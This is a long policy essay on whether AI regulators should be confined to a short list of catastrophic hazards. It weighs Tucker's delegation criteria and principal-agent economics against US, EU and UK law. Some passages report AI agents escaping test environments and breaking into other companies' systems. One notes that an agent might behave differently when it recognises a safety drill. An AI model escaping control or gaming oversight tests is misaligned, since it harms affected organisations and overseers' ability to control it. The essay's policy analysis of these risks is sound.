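# Limiting AI regulators to a short list of catastrophic capabilities

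## What a regulator's mandate is and how it can be narrowed

Governments that regulate advanced AI have to decide how much to delegate to a regulator and how much to leave to elected lawmakers. Some proposals would give the regulator binding power over only a short list of dangers, such as a model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and leave the rest of AI policy to legislatures. Supporters say a short list meets the conditions under which a democracy may give power to unelected officials, relying chiefly on criteria from Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England. Critics say the list either omits the danger of AI systems escaping their developers' control or includes it without a way to measure it, and that it misses harms that build up slowly across society.

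Both sides are arguing about delegation, a legislature's grant of decision-making power to unelected officials. In food safety, for example, Congress cannot vote on each batch of spinach, so it sets the aim and the legal test and leaves an agency to apply them. Under the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, the US Food and Drug Administration may order a recall if it finds a reasonable probability that a food is adulterated (contaminated with salmonella, say) and that eating it will cause serious illness or death. It must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily.

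A regulator's mandate consists of the purposes the law gives it and the powers it may use to pursue them. A food safety agency that has no power to enter a factory or order a recall can only publish advice. If the law gave it a recall power without stating a purpose, it could take a brand off the shelves for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a minister's dislike of the owner. For AI, the powers range from demanding documents to testing a model, ordering changes to it and, at the strongest, blocking its release. Limiting the regulator to a short list of catastrophic capabilities greatly narrows its purposes, but can still leave it with the power to block a release.

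### The dangers in question

A catastrophic capability is something an AI model can do that could contribute to mass death or very large damage. A model that can find unknown flaws in a power grid's software and write working code to exploit them has such a capability, even if nobody ever uses it to do so.

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools that person already has. If 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with textbooks and a search engine, and 15 of another 100 complete it when they also have the model, the uplift is 5 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. It matters which figure a regulator uses, because a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 is a factor of five but only 0.4 percentage points.

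Loss of control means an AI system acting outside its developer's or operator's control in ways they cannot readily stop. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, escaped its closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Anthropic then warned that its own models had also got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. These agents were plainly outside their developers' control for a time, but a statute that used the term would still have to specify how hard a system must be to stop.

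Structural harm arises from many uses of AI combined, rather than from any single model or act. Suppose most government departments and large employers come to rely on AI from the same two or three companies. Even if each contract is sensible and each model passes its safety tests, those companies would still have power over public life that no voter agreed to. A regulator could not find this harm by testing a model before release, which is one reason structural harms fit badly on a list of capabilities.

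### Four ways to narrow a mandate

Imagine a statute with this clause:

> The Agency may forbid the release of any AI model that it considers dangerous.

The Agency could use its mandate against a model that helps build weapons, but also against one that gives bad tax advice or produces political content that the Agency's director finds alarming.

One way to narrow the clause is to list hazards. The legislature could replace "that it considers dangerous" with a list of two, "that could help a person make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure". The Agency's power would then no longer cover tax advice, but it would also no longer cover a model that criminals use to defraud pensioners on a huge scale. The exact wording matters, since "help a person" would leave out an agent that attacks a power station without being asked. Drafters who worry about such gaps can add a catch-all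 clause, such as "or that poses any other danger of similar gravity". This extends the power to dangers that are not on the list, but it also gives back much of the discretion that the list took away.

Something like a hazard list already guides the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. When the government gave AISI its present name in February 2025, Kyle (2025), then science secretary, told a Commons committee by letter that the institute's focus was serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse. The scope of the European Union's AI Act is much broader. *Article 93 Power to request measures*, from Springlex's annotated copy of the law, includes a definition under which a "systemic risk" may concern "public health, safety, public security, fundamental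 rights, or the society as a whole". The risk must come from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and be able to spread at scale, but an official could fit almost any serious complaint about AI within those limits.

A legislature can also narrow the mandate by severity, letting the Agency forbid a release only if the model "could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage", whatever the cause. This excludes most fraud but covers a weapon, a runaway agent or a trading system that crashes a market, provided the harm is large enough. The test is difficult to apply because the Agency must forecast the harm before release, and two honest experts' estimates for a rare disaster can differ by a factor of a hundred.

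Narrowing by coverage means limiting which developers and models the clause reaches. The legislature might add "by a company with annual revenue above $500 million". The same threshold appears in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft US bill that places reporting duties on "large frontier AI developers", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The EU uses computing power instead. Its AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. An accountant or an engineer can check such figures, but they are only indirectly linked to danger. Under the invented clause, a start-up with an alarming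 model and little revenue would not be covered.

Last, the legislature can require a trigger, a finding that somebody must make before the Agency may use its power. With the condition "if an independent evaluator has found, in tests of the model, that it has this capability", the director's suspicion is no longer enough. An outside body has to test the model and report a result, which takes time, and the developer can dispute the result. The AI Act's *Article 93* (official text, AI Act Service Desk), for example, lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". Oddly, the article requires that finding only for the request for mitigation. The stronger step of restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model need only be "necessary and appropriate".

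With all four restrictions in place, the invented clause looks like this:

> The Agency may forbid a company with annual revenue above $500 million from releasing an AI model if an independent evaluator has found by testing the model that it could help a person make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, and that such use could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

The Agency may now act only against a model that meets every condition. A bill that lists many hazards can therefore be very narrow in practice because its trigger is hard to meet. Similarly, the AI Act has broad purposes but applies its heaviest duties only to a small group of models. Anyone judging a short list has to check whether the list itself, rather than some other condition, narrows the regulator's mandate.

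It also matters who can change a mandate's terms. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, academia and civil society, argued that a narrow British bill should mostly leave thresholds, evaluation metrics and rules on access to models to competent authorities, because AI changes too fast for Parliament to keep up. That is sensible for a computing threshold that may be out of date in two years. But an agency that can move its own threshold can widen its own mandate, so the more a legislature leaves open, the less it limits the agency. The paper also argued that a bill limited to the safety of the most capable models made sense only if the government gave existing regulators the money and powers to deal with other AI harms.

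### Who can bind a company now

The EU has the fullest set of powers. Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for developers of general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91*, the Commission can request documents and information. Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model, with help from independent experts, and request access to it, including its source code. According to the Future of Life Institute's guide, a developer who withholds information, refuses access or ignores a requested measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. The Act applies to any company that puts its model on the EU market, wherever its headquarters are.

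These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in early December the Commission was assessing replies from the two companies about agents that had hacked Hugging Face and three other firms, and that formal probes could open that month. The power to pull a model from the market has yet to be tested in a real case.

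AISI has no binding powers. It has tested leading models before release since it was founded in 2023, but only because companies let it. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The institute had no legal means of insisting on access during that time. It also cannot act on what it finds. In a House of Lords debate in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, one peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their launch, and that Anthropic released them anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the models beforehand.

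*Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the British arrangements. They include the lack of any statutory power to see models, require incident reports or halt deployment, and the lack of a definition of which harms and risks society will accept. Proposals to fill the gaps differ on whether the body that tests models should also enforce the rules. In its paper, the Tony Blair Institute opposed making AISI a regulator, arguing that it would lose its standing as a trusted technical body. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Britain could accept both arguments by keeping AISI as the tester and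 giving a separate body the power to issue orders.

The US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department that the Trump administration now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It evaluates advanced models and plays a part in the government's framework for testing them before deployment (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The framework is voluntary and concerns hacking capabilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House finalised it in August without publishing it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). CAISI is also becoming less distant from elected politicians. Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House,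 and *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) described staff whom the administration had asked to report informally to an office there.

The Commerce Department, unlike CAISI, administers binding laws, including US export controls. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the government had used these controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic found the order too complex to apply person by person and suspended the models for every customer. The Cato Institute objected that the government had never used export controls this way before and that the evaluation behind the order was obscure. Congress had not written the controls for this purpose, and companies had no published test for what would trigger them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills, now before Congress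 or in draft, that would instead set up a new regulator within the department and let the government block dangerous models.

None of the three governments has yet combined a short list of hazards with a standing power to stop a release. The AI Office has that power, but its definition of risk is very broad. AISI focuses on fewer concerns but can't stop a release, and Washington has improvised. The case for combining such a list with that power depends on whether the list would make the regulator's power clearer and more legitimate than these arrangements do, and on how much serious harm the list would miss.

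## Political theory: the criteria for delegation applied to each AI hazard

Voters can remove a government whose AI policy they dislike, but not the officials of an agency that wrongly blocks or allows a model. Tucker (2018) starts from this difference in *Unelected Power*. The book is mainly about central banks, which took on large new powers after the 2008 financial crisis, but he meant its principles to apply to any agency that a legislature shields from everyday politics. He calls such an agency independent if its policymakers control their own policy instruments, have job security and do not depend on an annual vote for their budget.

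### Why expertise is not enough

The usual reason for having a specialist agency regulate AI is that most legislators know little about it. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, Tucker replies that experts could publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. A minister doesn't need to know how to test a model's grasp of virology to read the testers' report and act on it. Britain's AI Security Institute already comes close to this arrangement, since it tests models and gives advice but cannot give orders. If the only problem is that AI is too technical for Parliament, a well-funded institute of that kind solves it, so that problem alone doesn't justify letting an unelected official stop a release.

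Tucker's reason for delegation is that politicians have difficulty keeping promises. Monetary policy is the standard case. A government promises low inflation, but before an election it would gain from cutting interest rates to start a short boom. Businesses and workers know this, so they raise prices and wage demands in advance, and the country gets the inflation without much of the boom. A central banker who is not running for office, and whose reputation depends on meeting the inflation target, can make the promise believable.

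Suppose a law forbids the release of AI models that fail a biological safety test, and a minister enforces it. Three months before an election, a popular company's new model fails. The company warns that a foreign rival will release an equivalent model first. The attack that a ban might prevent may also never happen, so the minister has strong reasons to grant an exception. If companies expect exceptions, they have less reason to spend money on safeguards, and the law loses much of its value even before the minister grants one.

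On its own, this argument would justify far too much delegation. In the same essay, Tucker concedes that commitment problems affect every part of government, and he mentions that the economist Alan Blinder once floated delegating much more of government to bodies like the Federal Reserve. Politicians break promises about tax as readily as promises about inflation, yet almost nobody wants an independent agency to set income tax. So Tucker adds conditions that leave large choices about who gets what and about basic values to elected politicians.

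### The seven criteria

The appendix to Tucker's book, reprinted in Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, sets out seven delegation criteria. A legislature should entrust a task to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if all of the following hold:

1. The legislature can specify the goal. It must also be able to monitor progress, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the agency had kept the commitment. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has a main duty to further the interests of citizens "in relation to communications matters" and those of consumers in the relevant markets. Tucker, writing in Prospect's *Can it be right that Ofcom is so very powerful?* (2020), called this "vague to the point of being vacuous".
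2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost. Nobody seriously campaigns for more financial crises. Tucker contrasts this with environmental policy, where Americans disagree about the aim itself, so that an insulated agency would be taking one side's part.
3. The government has a problem committing credibly to a settled policy. If it has no such problem, politicians can decide for themselves with expert advice.
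4. People can be confident that the agency's instruments will work, and there are relevant experts outside the agency. The outsiders can judge its performance and suggest improvements.
5. The agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or choices that shift political power. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of the book, recounts Tucker's example of the Federal Housing Finance Agency. Congress asked it to extend home ownership, limit risk and protect the financial system, and left it to choose between them when they conflict. That choice helps decide who can get a mortgage.
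6. The legislature's committees can oversee the agency and, separately, the policy regime. An agency may carry out a law well after the law has stopped making sense.
7. Society can give the agency's officials enough esteem to hold them to the goal. They will never face the voters, so they need some other reason to resist pressure, and Tucker relies on their professional and public reputation.

Sources differ on how strictly to apply Tucker's seven criteria. Money and Banking describes Tucker as treating them as necessary and sufficient. The American Interest calls them demanding and perhaps rarely satisfied, and takes them as a guide to best practice. On the strict reading, an AI hazard that fails one criterion should stay off the regulator's list. The looser reading seems more realistic, because even the Federal Reserve does not fully meet the criteria. Money and Banking found that Congress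 had set no quantified goal for the Fed's work on financial stability and that the tools were still in development, but it considered the case for independence compelling anyway.

### Five hazards against the criteria

Four of the hazards are already familiar: biological uplift, cyberattack capability, loss of control and structural harm. The fifth, automated AI research, is the use of AI systems to design and train their successors. Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could test them or legislate for them.

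The table assumes an independent regulator with the power to block a release. The verdicts come from applying Tucker's criteria and are not his own. Esteem has no row because it would depend on how people saw the regulator's officials, regardless of the hazard.

| Criterion | Biological uplift | Cyberattack capability | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Structural harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
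| Goal the legislature can specify and monitor | Mostly. A law can cap uplift, and trials can estimate it. | Partly. Testers can count the systems a model breaks into, but defenders use the same skill. | Partly. A law can define an escape, but no agreed test gives the chance of one. | Partly. Developers can report how much research their models do, but no agreed level marks the danger. | No. Officials can count market shares, but no agreed level marks a harm to democracy. |
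| Stable preferences about a major social cost | Yes. Nobody campaigns for easier access to biological weapons. | Mostly. Nobody defends attacks on hospitals, but security researchers want capable tools. | Probably. Few people defend escapes, but they disagree about how much to give up to prevent them. | No. Some people want faster research for medicine or national advantage; others want it slowed. | No. Parties disagree about how much power companies should have. |
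| Problem of keeping commitments | Yes. A ban has a visible cost, and nobody sees the attack it prevents. | Yes. Governments may also want the capability for their own agencies. | Yes. Fear of a foreign rival makes exceptions tempting. | Yes, and acute. A country that slows its research may lose its lead. | Yes. Governments can come to depend on the companies they should restrain. |
| Instruments that work, and outside experts | Partly. A ban works until someone else offers a similar model for download. Outside experts exist. | Partly. Downloads are again a gap, and repairing software may do more than blocking models. Outside experts exist. | Weak. Agents have escaped existing controls, and many experts work for developers. | Weak. The research happens inside a company, before any release. | No. Competition law and public purchasing fit better, and other bodies control them. |
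| No big choices about distribution, values or political power | Mostly. Some biologists lose a useful tool. | Partly. Those who get a restricted model can defend themselves first. | Partly. Someone must decide how much risk is acceptable. | No. The regulator would influence the pace of economic and military change. | No. The distribution of power is the subject itself. |
| Oversight by the legislature | Partly. Publishing test details could help attackers. | Partly. Testers can publish flaws only after companies fix them. | Partly. Committees depend on companies to report incidents. | Weak. The evidence is in companies' internal records. | Yes. Much of the evidence is public. |

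Biological uplift meets the criteria best, as supporters of a short list would expect, but the first criterion is harder to meet than it appears. A central bank's overseers get a new inflation figure every month, whereas a biological safety regulator's overseers are watching for an attack that may never happen. If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 5% a year, there would still be a 60% chance of ten years without one. If it were 0.1% a year, the chance would be 99%. A legislature could therefore learn very little from a decade without an attack about whether its regulator is effective. It would have to monitor an intermediate measure, such as how models perform in uplift trials, and the regulator's goal would be clear only to the extent that the link between trial results and the danger is clear.

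Secrecy adds to the problem. Tucker complains that bank supervisors say they cannot publish the condition of the banks they supervise, so outsiders cannot hold the supervisors to account until a bank fails. He calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks it is incompatible with democratic values. A regulator that blocks a model based on biological tests it cannot publish would be in much the same position. It could at least publish its thresholds and how often it has used its powers, and show the detailed results to a committee in private.

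The difficulty with cyberattack capability is mainly in deciding how to distribute protection. If a model can find flaws in banks' software, the regulator might allow its release only to selected defenders. These would probably include large banks but might not include small hospitals. A legislature could state in advance who has priority, but if it doesn't, the regulator will have to decide who stays vulnerable for longer.

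### Failures that a legislature could repair

Loss of control and structural harm both fail parts of the test, but for different reasons. Tucker distinguishes tasks that could meet his principles if redesigned from tasks that never could. If an independent agency already has a task that redesign could fix, he sees a legitimacy problem that the legislature can correct. If a task could never meet the principles, he thinks it sensible to leave it with elected politicians. He also recognises that keeping a task under political control when it could meet the principles wastes an opportunity to make people better off.

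On this view, politicians should handle structural harm. Better tests would not settle how much influence three companies should have over public services, because people disagree about how much is acceptable and not just about how to measure it. Loss of control looks more like a task that a legislature could redesign. Almost everyone wants to keep AI agents inside their test environments, and the difficulty is measuring the risk and finding instruments that work.

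Tucker's treatment of financial stability suggests one way to do this. He found that nobody had proposed a goal for managing the credit cycle that a legislature could monitor. So he reframed the goal as resilience, meaning that the financial system should keep providing its core services under stress, with politicians choosing or approving the degree of resilience. A law on loss of control could similarly require each frontier developer to detect and stop an escaping agent within ten minutes in 99 of 100 surprise drills, rather than tell the regulator to prevent escapes. Congress could understand that standard and check whether developers met it. However, an agent that recognised a drill might behave differently in a real escape.

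Evidence of stable preferences is thinner for loss of control than for biological weapons. In September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders about incidents of models escaping human oversight. It asked for binding safety standards set by government rather than companies. The range of signatories suggests that the concern has spread beyond AI specialists, but finding out what the public wants requires surveys. People who share the aim may also disagree sharply about the regulatory regime. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that a draft bill from Anthropic, which calls for safety rules, would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

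Politicians may find a promise about automated AI research harder to keep than one about any other hazard, because the pressure from rivals would be so strong. But people have not agreed on what the promise should be, and an insulated regulator would have to decide how fast the technology should advance. Tucker's distinction between advice and power is useful here. For financial problems that do not threaten stability, he suggests that any powers could go to the elected executive, with the central bank perhaps giving public advice. An AI regulator could similarly have the power to inspect companies' research and publish its findings, but not to stop the research. Its mandate can therefore cover more hazards for monitoring than for binding orders.

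A list would still omit hazards that nobody has thought of. A catch-all clause is one answer. In the appendix reprinted by Money and Banking, Tucker offers another. He wants the law to set out in advance what happens when an agency reaches the limits of its powers during a disaster. Only the legislature, or the elected executive using powers the legislature has given it, should extend them. For AI, a statute might let a minister add a hazard to the list for 90 days and require a vote in Parliament to keep it there. The regulator could then respond to a new danger without expanding its own powers. The procedure would be too slow for a danger that developed in hours, and a minister could refuse to use it for the same electoral reasons that led to delegation.

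### A regulator inside the Commerce Department

Tucker wrote the seven criteria for agencies insulated from both the elected executive and the legislature. The three American bills of 2026 would instead put their regulator in the Commerce Department. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require the regulator's approval before the release of any advanced model, as Hashim and colleagues describe. Unless the final text protects the regulator's head from dismissal, the president could replace that official over decisions he disliked.

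Tucker treats agencies of this kind separately. He gives the example of the Environmental Protection Agency, over which the president has day-to-day leverage. He thinks this gives the agency "some democratic cover", since voters can punish a president for what it does. So a Commerce Department regulator would have more room than an independent one to deal with hazards where preferences are unsettled or its decisions create winners and losers. The cover is incomplete because voters choose a president for many reasons, and a decision about which hospitals may use a restricted model will rarely be one of them.

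A commitment problem is the main reason to delegate to an independent agency, but a regulator that answers to the commerce secretary can do little to solve it, because the politician who might want an exception is in charge of the official who would have to refuse. The department that used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026 could approve a favoured company's model just as quickly. An official's esteem among colleagues is also less protection if the president can dismiss that official at any time.

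A regulator inside a government department has an even greater need for a clear goal. Tucker argues that a specific objective limits politicians' ability to change policy by changing personnel. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, has to protect investors, keep markets fair and help companies raise capital. Tucker noted in 2018 that the Trump administration had appointed a chair who planned to put more emphasis on raising capital. Congress did not need to change the law for this. If an AI regulator were told to promote both safety and American leadership without ranking them, a new administration could shift its priorities in the same way.

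The criteria about effective instruments and legislative oversight apply wherever the regulator sits, since giving an ineffective power to a president doesn't make it effective. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo 2025) explains that American law also requires Congress to give any agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and to be extremely explicit when it delegates questions of major significance. The Supreme Court has also ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of their own statutes. A regulator that relied on a vague catch-all clause to block a major model would therefore risk losing in court.

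Supporters of a short list can use only part of Tucker's argument. He demands tight limits partly because independent officials are hard to remove, but Commerce Department officials are easier to remove. His criteria strongly support defining each hazard precisely in these bills, but give less support for keeping the list short.

### What a regulator neglects when one hazard is easier to measure

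So far the first criterion has favoured hazards that a legislature can monitor. Economists have found that rewarding people for what is easy to monitor can lead them to neglect other work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with schools that pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics argue that teachers will spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shows when the critics are right to prefer a flat salary.

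In the simplest version, an agent, here the teacher, divides effort between two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. B₁ is the benefit to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the benefit of a little more on the other. If the tasks compete for the same hours one for one, the best reward for the measured task is B₁ − B₂. When the two tasks are equally important and effort is evenly divided, B₁ equals B₂ and the best reward is zero. The model assumes that people do some work without a bonus, so a bonus for the measured task would draw effort away from the unmeasured one.

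The result is more extreme when the unmeasured task is essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder renovating a house, who may finish on time but do careless work. If the job is worthless without care, and the owner can measure only punctuality, the best contract contains no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk.

Numbers help regulators when legislators hold hearings, approve budgets and confirm appointments, even though funding is not tied directly to the number of models tested. A regulator can report 40 completed biological evaluations to a committee, but it has much less to show for a year spent studying how agents might escape in ways that nobody has yet seen.

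A small example gives a sense of the cost. Suppose a regulator has 10 units of effort to divide between two equally important hazards, one easy to measure and one hard. The harm it averts on each hazard is the square root of its effort there, so each extra unit achieves less than the last:

| Effort on measured hazard | Effort on unmeasured hazard | Total harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | √10 = 3.16 |
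| 9 | 1 | √9 + √1 = 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | √5 + √5 = 4.47 |

A regulator judged only on the measured hazard would put all its effort there and avert 3.16, while an even split would avert 4.47, or 41% more. The result would also be 3.16 if the law listed only the measured hazard, or if it listed both but committees continued to ask about only one. Adding loss of control to a short list, as some critics want, therefore would not ensure that the regulator works on it.

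The size of the loss depends on the assumption that the hazards are equally important and that effort reduces them equally well. If a unit of effort on the unmeasured hazard averted half as much harm, the best division would avert 3.54, and ignoring that hazard would lose about 11% of the total. If it averted a tenth as much, the loss would be about 0.5%. A supporter of a short list could therefore accept the model and still argue that regulators don't yet know how to reduce the risk of losing control, so work on it would achieve little. But if the omitted hazard were twice as important, the best division would avert 7.07, and the narrow regulator would avert less than half of that.

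There is evidence that public agencies behave roughly as the model predicts. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) uses the US Forest Service as a case study and argues that agencies systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. Some observers have accused the Service of favouring timber production over its other duties. Biber's argument depends on the conflict between goals as much as on the difficulty of measuring them. If the same tests of an AI model revealed both its biological knowledge and its tendency to evade controls, work on one hazard would help with the other, and a regulator would neglect less than the example implies.

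Foreign aid provides a larger body of evidence. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Frequent Reporting of Quantitative Accountability Measures Can Undermine Bureaucratic Performance* draws on a database of more than 14,000 projects over 40 years. Aid agencies did better when they could act independently than when their overseers supervised them tightly with narrow measures. Independence helped more in projects whose outcomes were hard to measure. Aid work differs greatly from AI testing, but the finding gives reason to doubt that a precise numerical goal would improve a regulator's work on loss of control.

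It also raises some difficulty for Tucker, who wants agencies to have a monitorable objective so that officials' reputations depend on meeting it. The more their reputations depend on it, the more reason they have to neglect everything else. Tucker acknowledges this, citing Holmstrom and Milgrom, and proposes giving each of an agency's missions its own policy committee. Most members would serve on only one committee, while a few would sit on several and pass information between them. An AI regulator could have one committee for biological and cyber hazards and another for loss of control. At least some senior officials would then have no biological results to report and would have to account for their work on AI escapes.

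### The case for a focused mission

The strongest theoretical support for a short list comes from work on officials' careers. In many organisations, people work hard to show their ability rather than to earn a bonus. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) models workers who try to influence the market's view of their future productivity. This model fits a regulator's staff better than one based on piece rates, since many will hope for promotion or a later job elsewhere.

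*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1998), the companion paper on government agencies, finds that multiple missions weaken officials' incentives. The problem is worse when missions are "fuzzy", meaning outsiders are unsure which ones an agency is really pursuing. An official with a single known task can build a reputation for doing it well. If an official has five tasks and does badly at one, outsiders may not know whether that person was idle or busy with the other four. The model also implies that agencies with several missions receive less autonomy, and that specialisation strengthens officials' incentives.

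In the same example, suppose a short list motivates staff so much that the regulator produces 13 units of effort instead of 10. All of it goes to the measured hazard and averts 3.61, still well below the 4.47 averted by splitting the original 10 evenly. To match the even split, focus would have to double the regulator's effort to 20 units. That seems a lot to expect from a clearer mission, although the comparison is unfair to a short list if a regulator with two missions would never split its effort evenly in practice.

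The argument still allows a regulator for the second hazard. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when an employer can divide tasks between two people, one should get the tasks that are easy to measure and the other those that are hard to measure. The employer can then reward the first person strongly for results without drawing effort away from the second person's work. For AI, one body could test models for biological and cyber capabilities and have its results judged against published targets. Another could work on loss of control under looser oversight, such as periodic review by outside experts. If each had 5 units of effort, together they would avert 4.47. If focus also raised each body's effort by 30%, they would avert 5.10.

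These gains depend on the legislature creating and funding the second body. If it never does, and the first body keeps all 10 units, the total stays at 3.16. If the legislature cuts the first body's budget to 5 in expectation of a second body that it never funds, the total falls to 2.24, which is worse than making no change. Giving the second body even 1 of the 10 units raises the total to 4.00 and closes almost two-thirds of the gap. However, the square-root formula may overstate what a very small office can achieve, because such an office may spend its whole budget on rent and recruitment.

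Separation can also cause problems. Commentators blamed the offshore drilling regulator after the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010, but Carrigan, in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, warns that separating conflicting missions, or ranking some above others, can lead to neglected goals or poor coordination. Two AI regulators might request the same model at the same time and reach incompatible conclusions about it. One could approve the model because it had passed its biological tests while the other was still investigating an escape.

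Biber describes two ways for a second agency to influence the first. It can comment on the first agency's decisions, which takes little effort but is easy to ignore, or it can have the power to block them. The Fish and Wildlife Service has something like this blocking power when other federal agencies' plans threaten endangered species, and this leads to more litigation and delay. Tucker's criteria would favour starting with comment for a hazard that nobody can yet measure well, and adding a power to block once there was a standard that a legislature could monitor.

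Britain might not need a new institution for the harms that a short list omits. The Tony Blair Institute's argument for a narrow bill depended on ministers giving existing regulators the money and powers to deal with those harms. A legislature could meet that condition in the same statute as the hazard list by naming the body responsible for each omitted harm and giving it a budget. If it leaves this to a later bill, the regulator for the listed hazards may remain the only AI regulator.

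## Legal texts: which hazards laws, codes and bills name

In April 2024 four US senators, including Mitt Romney, proposed that the federal government oversee advanced AI only for biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), reproduced in the document archive AGORA, would require a developer to get a licence before releasing any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The licensing body could consider only the model's safeguards against those four threats. It might let anyone download a low-risk model but restrict a riskier one to vetted customers.

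Romney and four U.S. Senate colleagues introduced a bill along these lines in December 2024, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). It added radiological weapons to the list and replaced the licence with a power to forbid deployment. A new office in the Commerce Department would design an evaluation, and developers would run it on their own models and send in the results. The office could then review a model for up to 90 days. The head of the office could prohibit the model's deployment after finding that it posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security from any of the five hazards. The developer could appeal to the commerce secretary.

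### A list the regulator could not go beyond

S. 5616 would have barred the office from requiring developers to use its evaluation to test for any risk outside the bill's list. The office would have had to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" at least every two years, but it could only have reported them to Congress. Tucker would probably approve of this arrangement, but it would have been slow. The first study was due within three years of enactment, so even if Congress had passed the bill at once, a formal warning about a new hazard might not have arrived until the end of 2027.

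The bill also required the evaluation to look for uplift, meaning an increase in a person's ability to create one of the listed threats. The office had to set the baseline, which was how able a person is to do so without access to a covered model. This comparison makes sense for a novice who wants to produce a toxin, but it is hard to apply to an agent that attacks a power station unprompted, because there is no person whose abilities the office could compare with and without the model. An office determined to act might have stretched the word "cyber" to cover the attack, but it would have had much more trouble with an agent that only escaped and hid.

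Romney introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed 15 days later, when that Congress ended and he retired from the Senate. No American law since then has combined a hazard list with a power to forbid release, although several later texts have longer lists.

The table compares the early list with the main later texts whose definitions are settled enough for comparison. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

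| Text | Hazards named | Severity threshold | Coverage | Strongest power | Catch-all clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate framework (April 2024) | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats | None | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Refuse or restrict a licence | No. The regulator reports new risks to Congress. |
| S. 5616 (December 2024) | CBRN and cyber risks | A risk to national security, with no number | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Forbid deployment | No. The regulator reports new risks to Congress. |
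| California's SB 53 (2025) | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | No |
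| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's list | Close to California's | Close to California's | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | No |
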